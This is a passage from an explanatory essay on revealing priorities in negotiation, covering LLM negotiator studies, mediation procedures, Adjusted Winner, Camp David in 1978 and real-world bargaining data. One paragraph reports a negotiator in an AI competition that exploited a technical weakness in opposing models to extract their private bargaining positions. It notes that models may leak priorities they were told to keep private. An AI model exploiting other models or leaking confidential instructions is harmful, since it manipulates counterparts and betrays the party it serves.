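These averages exclude negotiations without a valid agreement. Without the module, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than the students, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse. With the module, none of the 13 models did significantly worse than the students. The module mainly helped the weaker models, since GPT-5 had little room to improve.

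Zhu and colleagues also tested the first half of the module by itself on 12 of the models. Recording offers and rating the other side's priorities significantly improved the results of three models, and adding the planning step raised that to six. This fits the car negotiations, where sellers knew the buyer's priorities but didn't use them to get something in return. The poor results in *Mind or Message* may not apply to the strongest models, since GPT-5 realised far more of the possible gain than the older GPT-4.1, which managed 81%.

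A computer negotiator's instructions can also affect its results. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiators that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, which then took part in about 120,000 negotiations. The instructions with the best overall results told the model to prepare by working out its own priorities, the other side's likely priorities and what each side might not know. This negotiator ranked in the 99th percentile for creating joint value and the 93rd for claiming it. Its instructions covered much else besides priorities, so the result doesn't show how much the part about priorities contributed.

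Negotiators with more dominant instructions asked more direct questions. When they reached agreement, they earned more for themselves but created less joint value, so they may have used the answers mainly to claim a larger share. The negotiator that claimed the most value exploited a technical weakness in the opposing models, rather than ordinary questions, to make them reveal their bargaining positions. Its opponents gave the experience some of the worst ratings in the competition. A language model may therefore disclose its priorities even when instructed to keep them private.

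## Third-party procedures and records of real negotiations

A party that reveals its priorities to the other side may put itself at a disadvantage, but it can reveal them to an outsider instead. Barzanti and Mastroleo (2012), in *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods*, describe the usual arrangement, in which each party privately tells the outsider what it wants and the outsider looks for an efficient agreement.

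Suppose A tells a mediator that issue 1 matters most to her, and B tells the mediator that issue 2 matters most to him. The mediator can ask each of them privately whether they would accept (i, iii), and announce it only if both say yes. If B says no, B never learns that A was willing. This lowers c, the points A loses if her proposal is rejected. If c falls from 8 points to 1, A needs to be only 11% sure of B's ranking, instead of 50%, to propose the trade.

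Confidentiality protects A from B, but B can still lie to the mediator, just as he could to A, by saying that issue 1 matters most to him in the hope of getting (ii, iii). Whether the lie helps him depends on how the mediator turns answers into proposals, and any rule for doing so is still subject to the incentive constraints. A also has to trust the mediator to keep her answers secret and to have no stake in the outcome.

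Mediators differ in how much they look for trades. *Settlements and Resolutions* describes a 1994 study of divorce mediation in which Kressel and colleagues compared mediators who tried to solve the couple's problems with those who mainly pushed for a settlement. The problem-solvers' agreements benefited both sides more, and the couples got on better afterwards. However, problem-solving may have been easier with couples who were already on better terms.

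### A single text

A mediator can also learn the parties' priorities from their criticism. In the single-text procedure, associated with the Harvard negotiation scholar Roger Fisher, the mediator writes a draft and asks each side what is wrong with it. He revises it and asks again until he can't improve it further, and only then asks each side to accept or reject it.

If the first draft is the compromise, A will complain most about issue 1 and B about issue 2, so the mediator can propose (i, iii) in the next draft. Neither side has made an offer, so neither has a concession to regret if the talks fail. They also have less reason to distrust a mediator's draft than a proposal from the other side.

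The drafts can still give away what the parties told the mediator. Barzanti and Mastroleo show this for a mathematical version of the procedure in *An Improved Two-Party Negotiation Over Continues Issues Method Secure Against Manipulatory Behavior* (2012). Each party tells the mediator in which direction it would most like to move the draft. If these directions are g₁ and g₂, written as arrows of length 1, the mediator announces the average,

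g = (g₁ + g₂)/2,

and moves the draft that way until one party would lose by going further. But A knows g₁ and hears g, so she can calculate B's direction as 2g − g₁. In Barzanti and Mastroleo's example, one such calculation is enough to work out the other side's preferences completely, and a party that knows them can then gain by misstating its own. If both do this, they end up with an inefficient agreement.

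Their remedy is for each party to answer with a random direction that is correct only on average. In simulations where the mediator gave up after five failed attempts in a row, the final draft's distance from efficiency was still only about 1.6% of the starting distance. But the randomness hides less from an opponent who collects many answers about the same draft, because those answers would average out to the truth.

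### Improving a deal after signing it

Raiffa (1985), in *Post-settlement settlements*, proposed looking for a better agreement after the parties have reached one. As Weiss explains in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, the parties pause before carrying out the deal and ask whether they can improve it. A third party can search for a better deal, while each side keeps the signed one as a fallback.

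Suppose A and B have signed the compromise, worth 36 points to each. They then tell a third party their priorities, and he proposes (i, iii), worth 44 to each. If either refuses, the compromise stands, so A no longer risks losing the deal by discussing her priorities. She also has some protection against lies. If B misstates his ranking to get (ii, iii), which is worth only 28 to her, she can refuse and keep her 36 points.

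B can still hold out for most of the extra value. The prospect of a second round may also make the first round harder, since each side wants a strong fallback. Pratt and Zeckhauser's best rule for honest reports depends on a promise not to renegotiate, which a second round would break.

The procedure also seems to be little known. In *Postsettlement settlements*, an enthusiast for Raiffa's idea recalls never meeting a businessperson who had heard of it.

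### Dividing 100 points

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor's Adjusted Winner procedure uses rules set in advance to turn the parties' reported priorities into an agreement. Each party spreads 100 points over the issues, and whoever puts more points on an issue wins it. If one party has more points in total, it hands over part of what it won until the totals are equal. It starts with the issue on which the ratio between the two parties' points is closest to 1, because there it gives up the fewest points for each point the other side gains.

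*Some Results on Adjusted Winner* (Salame, Pacuit and Parikh, 2005) gives an example with three goods. Ann assigns them 10, 65 and 25 points, and Bob assigns them 7, 43 and 50. Ann wins the first two, worth 75 points to her, and Bob wins the third, worth 50 to him. She gives him the first good, which leaves her with 65 and him with 57. She then gives him about 7% of the second, which brings both to 60.2.

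If both parties report honestly, the result is efficient and neither would rather have the other's share. The procedure splits at most one issue, but no one knows in advance which one, so every issue has to be divisible. Money and land are easier to divide than the wording of an apology.

In the example of A and B, A's honest report is about 67/33 and B's is 33/67. Each wins the issue they care about more and gets 67 points.

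Now suppose B knows A's points and reports 66/34. A still wins issue 1, by a single point, and B still wins issue 2. But B now appears to have only 34 points to A's 67, so A has to give back part of issue 1. The share she keeps, p, has to satisfy

67p = 34 + 66(1 − p),

so p is about 0.75. On paper, each then has about 50 points. In fact, B has all of issue 2, worth 67 to him, and a quarter of issue 1, worth another 8.

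The same lie hurts B badly if A's points are really 60/40. B wins issue 1, which he doesn't much want, but loses issue 2 and has to give back about a fifth of issue 1.

| A's honest report | B's report | A's true points | B's true points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67/33 | 33/67 (honest) | 67 | 67 |
| 67/33 | 66/34 (false) | 50 | 75 |
| 60/40 | 33/67 (honest) | 63 | 63 |
| 60/40 | 66/34 (false) | 52 | 26 |

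B gains about 8 points from the lie if he is right about A and loses about 36 if he is wrong. If these are the only two possibilities, he must be about 82% sure that her points are 67/33 before he can expect to gain by lying. To lie profitably, a negotiator therefore needs to know the other side's priorities, which negotiators usually don't, and B needs to know how strong A's preference is as well as how she ranks the issues.

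The result can be even worse when both sides lie. If A expects B to be honest and reports 34/66, while B expects A to be honest and reports 66/34, each wins the issue it values less and gets 33 points. Salame and colleagues describe the same problem using an example with two paintings.

Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* that an honest party still always gets at least half of her points, whatever the other side reports. They also found that when both parties report strategically, and a suitable rule breaks ties, there are always reports from which neither party would gain by deviating. The resulting agreement is efficient by the parties' true preferences, and its joint gain is at least three quarters of what honesty would have produced. B's successful lie likewise mainly moves points from A to him, reducing the total only from 134 to about 126.

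Brams and Taylor also have a version that discourages lying, in which the parties share every issue in proportion to the points they put on it. If A and B are honest, each gets about two thirds of their main issue and one third of the other, for about 56 points. As long as A is honest, B can't get more by misreporting. But each party gets 11 points fewer than under Adjusted Winner with honest reports.

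Barzanti and Mastroleo study procedures that take two parties from an existing position to an efficient agreement. They prove that under any such procedure, if the parties know each other's preferences, at least one of them can gain by misreporting its own. If the procedure treats both parties alike, both can gain this way.

The theorem covers single-text procedures as well as one-step formulas. It assumes that the issues can vary continuously, that the procedure involves no chance and that the parties may claim a wide range of preferences. The linking mechanism limits what the parties can report, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. The theorem also assumes that a party who lies knows the other side's preferences. A mediator who keeps those preferences secret makes lying riskier, even if he can't detect the lies.

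### Camp David, 1978

The best-known case of differing priorities in diplomacy is the summit at Camp David in September 1978. Over 13 days, President Jimmy Carter mediated between Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin. Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai Peninsula since the war of 1967. TRANSCEND's *Camp David* gives the usual account, in which Egypt demanded all of Sinai and Israel refused. The solution came from looking at their reasons. Egypt cared most about sovereignty, and Israel about keeping Egyptian tanks away from its border, so Egypt could have the land back without stationing its army there.

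The documents suggest that this insight came before the summit. Before either leader arrived, Carter made a list, published as *Personal Note Prepared by President Carter*. It lists full Egyptian sovereignty in Sinai and security for Israel as already decided. Carter still had to find out how much each side would concede on the Israeli settlements and airfields in Sinai, and on the West Bank and Gaza, which Israel had also occupied in 1967.

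Sadat told Carter much of this in confidence. According to the Office of the Historian's *Draft Summary of Meetings*, an annotated chronology from the US State Department, he gave Carter a harsh opening proposal on 6 September, along with three typed pages of concessions he was prepared to make. But Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations*, a day-by-day account, reports that two days later Carter hinted to Begin that he already had several compromises from Sadat.

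The Israelis took longer to reveal their priorities. On 7 September Begin rebutted Sadat's proposal point by point, while Carter urged the Israelis to tell him what they needed. Four days later, on a walk at three in the morning, the foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, told Carter that the Sinai settlements were the most serious question. That evening Carter concluded from a talk with Dayan that the Israelis would accept failure rather than yield completely on the settlements. One reason was domestic politics. Another was that leaving would set a precedent for the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured from Syria. Carter wrote in his diary that the Americans had long suspected this but that the Israelis had never admitted it. He took the admission as a sign of growing trust.

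Meanwhile, the Americans were revising a single text. They gave the Israelis a draft on 10 September and argued over it with them until three the next morning. Later that day, they took a revised version to Sadat. The Egyptians replied with written comments, and on 13 September Carter spent most of the day redrafting with one adviser from each side. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, Carter had added the word "minor" to a passage on changes to the West Bank's borders to have something to bargain with later.

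By 15 September, Sadat's priorities were fairly clear. He agreed with Carter's summary that he could be flexible on the West Bank and Gaza if the agreement protected Palestinian rights, but not on land or sovereignty in Sinai. The next morning he said the settlers in Sinai could take time to leave but had to go. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Camp David II* (2000) explains that Sinai was not sacred to Begin, whereas the West Bank was part of the historic Land of Israel. Begin had said he would sooner lose his right eye and right hand than dismantle a single settlement, but on 16 September he agreed to let the Israeli parliament vote on removing those in Sinai.

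#### Other explanations for the agreement

At Camp David, Israel gave way on Sinai and Egypt on the West Bank. This looks like logrolling, but Sadat may have conceded on the West Bank because his fallback was worse than Begin's, rather than because he cared less about it. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, warned him before the summit in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* that a failure would badly damage Sadat, while Begin probably thought that it would not hurt him. The CIA (1978) expected Begin to be content with further talks, but thought Sadat needed a tangible gain.

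As mediator, Carter also had resources of his own, and his list of possible inducements for Israel included military credits and a defence pact. During the summit, the Israeli defence minister, Ezer Weizman, offered to give up the Sinai airfields if the United States replaced them. Princen (1991), in *Camp David*, argues that Carter wanted to act as a facilitator but that his position as president forced him to play power politics. A mediator who can offer inducements for concessions may get an agreement without learning much about how the parties would rank the issues on their own.

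The summit left the future of the West Bank and Gaza to later negotiations, and the Palestinians who lived there took no part in it, though they had a stake in the trade. A Brookings chapter (2016) concludes that, in hindsight, the accords succeeded only in resolving the dispute between Egypt and Israel. Negotiation researchers count only the gains of the two parties to a deal as joint gain, so this measure leaves out any effect on the Palestinians.

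#### Hindsight and missing records

Aziz and colleagues cite an analysis that found the Camp David agreement very close to what Adjusted Winner would have predicted. But Brams and Taylor published the procedure in the 1990s, and neither Sadat nor Begin divided 100 points among the issues, so someone else had to assign their points, knowing how the summit had ended. Someone who knows that Israel gave up Sinai and kept the West Bank will naturally give the West Bank more of Israel's points, and the procedure will then appear to predict the result.

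Even the official record is too incomplete to show what the points should have been. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* warns of significant gaps, especially for Carter's own meetings with the two delegations, so historians have to rely heavily on diaries and memoirs. Center for Israel Education's *September 11, 1978* adds that the American records are summaries, and that Israeli transcripts of the same conversations include material they leave out. Much of what historians know about Dayan's reasons comes from what Carter dictated afterwards.

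A priority that someone discloses in confidence may also be that person's own rather than the country's. In early 1977, Begin's predecessor, Yitzhak Rabin, told Carter that Israel's only interest in the West Bank was security, not sovereignty, though he would not reveal his bottom line in public. A participant recalls in The Cairo Review's *Reflections on Camp David at 40* that this seemed to make a deal on the West Bank possible. Begin took office a few months later, and his priority was sovereignty.

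The 1978 Camp David agreement almost didn't happen. On 15 September Sadat decided to go home, and the Americans began drafting a speech to announce failure. If he had left, the same positions on the settlements might now be used as an example of a conflict with nothing to trade. Negotiation textbooks are less likely to use the Camp David summit of July 2000, where Israeli and Palestinian leaders failed to reach an agreement. The West Bank, where over 150,000 Israelis then lived, was central for both sides, so there was less chance of trading it for something else. Cases that people retell because they succeeded can't show how often differing priorities lead to a deal.

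### Used cars and strikes

Studying large sets of ordinary negotiations avoids selecting only famous successes. In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Bradley Larsen studied about 270,000 sequences of bids and offers at wholesale used-car auctions in the United States. The seller of each car sets a secret minimum price. If the bidding doesn't reach it, the seller and the highest bidder take turns making offers.

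Larsen estimated what the cars were worth to buyers and sellers, then compared the traders' gains with the most that any procedure could achieve given their private information, a limit Myerson and Satterthwaite had shown how to calculate. The traders realised between 80% and 91% of that limit. Private information therefore can't fully explain the failures, since a better procedure could in principle have recovered the other 9% to 20% without anyone knowing more at the start.

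These figures don't include the loss that private information makes unavoidable. In the example where both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best procedure realises about 84% of the possible gains. Traders who achieved 80% to 91% of that would realise 67% to 77% of all possible gains. Real car values are distributed differently, so this calculation only illustrates how the two losses combine.

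The traders also bargained only over price, so Larsen's results don't show whether they would have found a trade between price and, for example, delivery.

Labour negotiations cover many issues and seldom break down for long. According to figures that Jackson and colleagues take from John Kennan, the United States has lost an average of about 20 minutes per worker per year to strikes since 1990. The average loss was about a third of a day in Canada and less than that in Spain, which is more prone to strikes.

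Averaging strike time over all workers makes strikes look rarer in negotiations than they are, because most workers aren't renegotiating a contract in any given year. If one in twenty were, an average of 20 minutes lost per worker would mean nearly seven hours for each worker in a negotiation. That is still less than a day, so long strikes would remain the exception.

When unions and employers sign a contract, strike figures can't show how many trades they missed. To count them, researchers would need a record of both sides' priorities from before the talks, but negotiators have good reason not to write their priorities down where the other side might find them.
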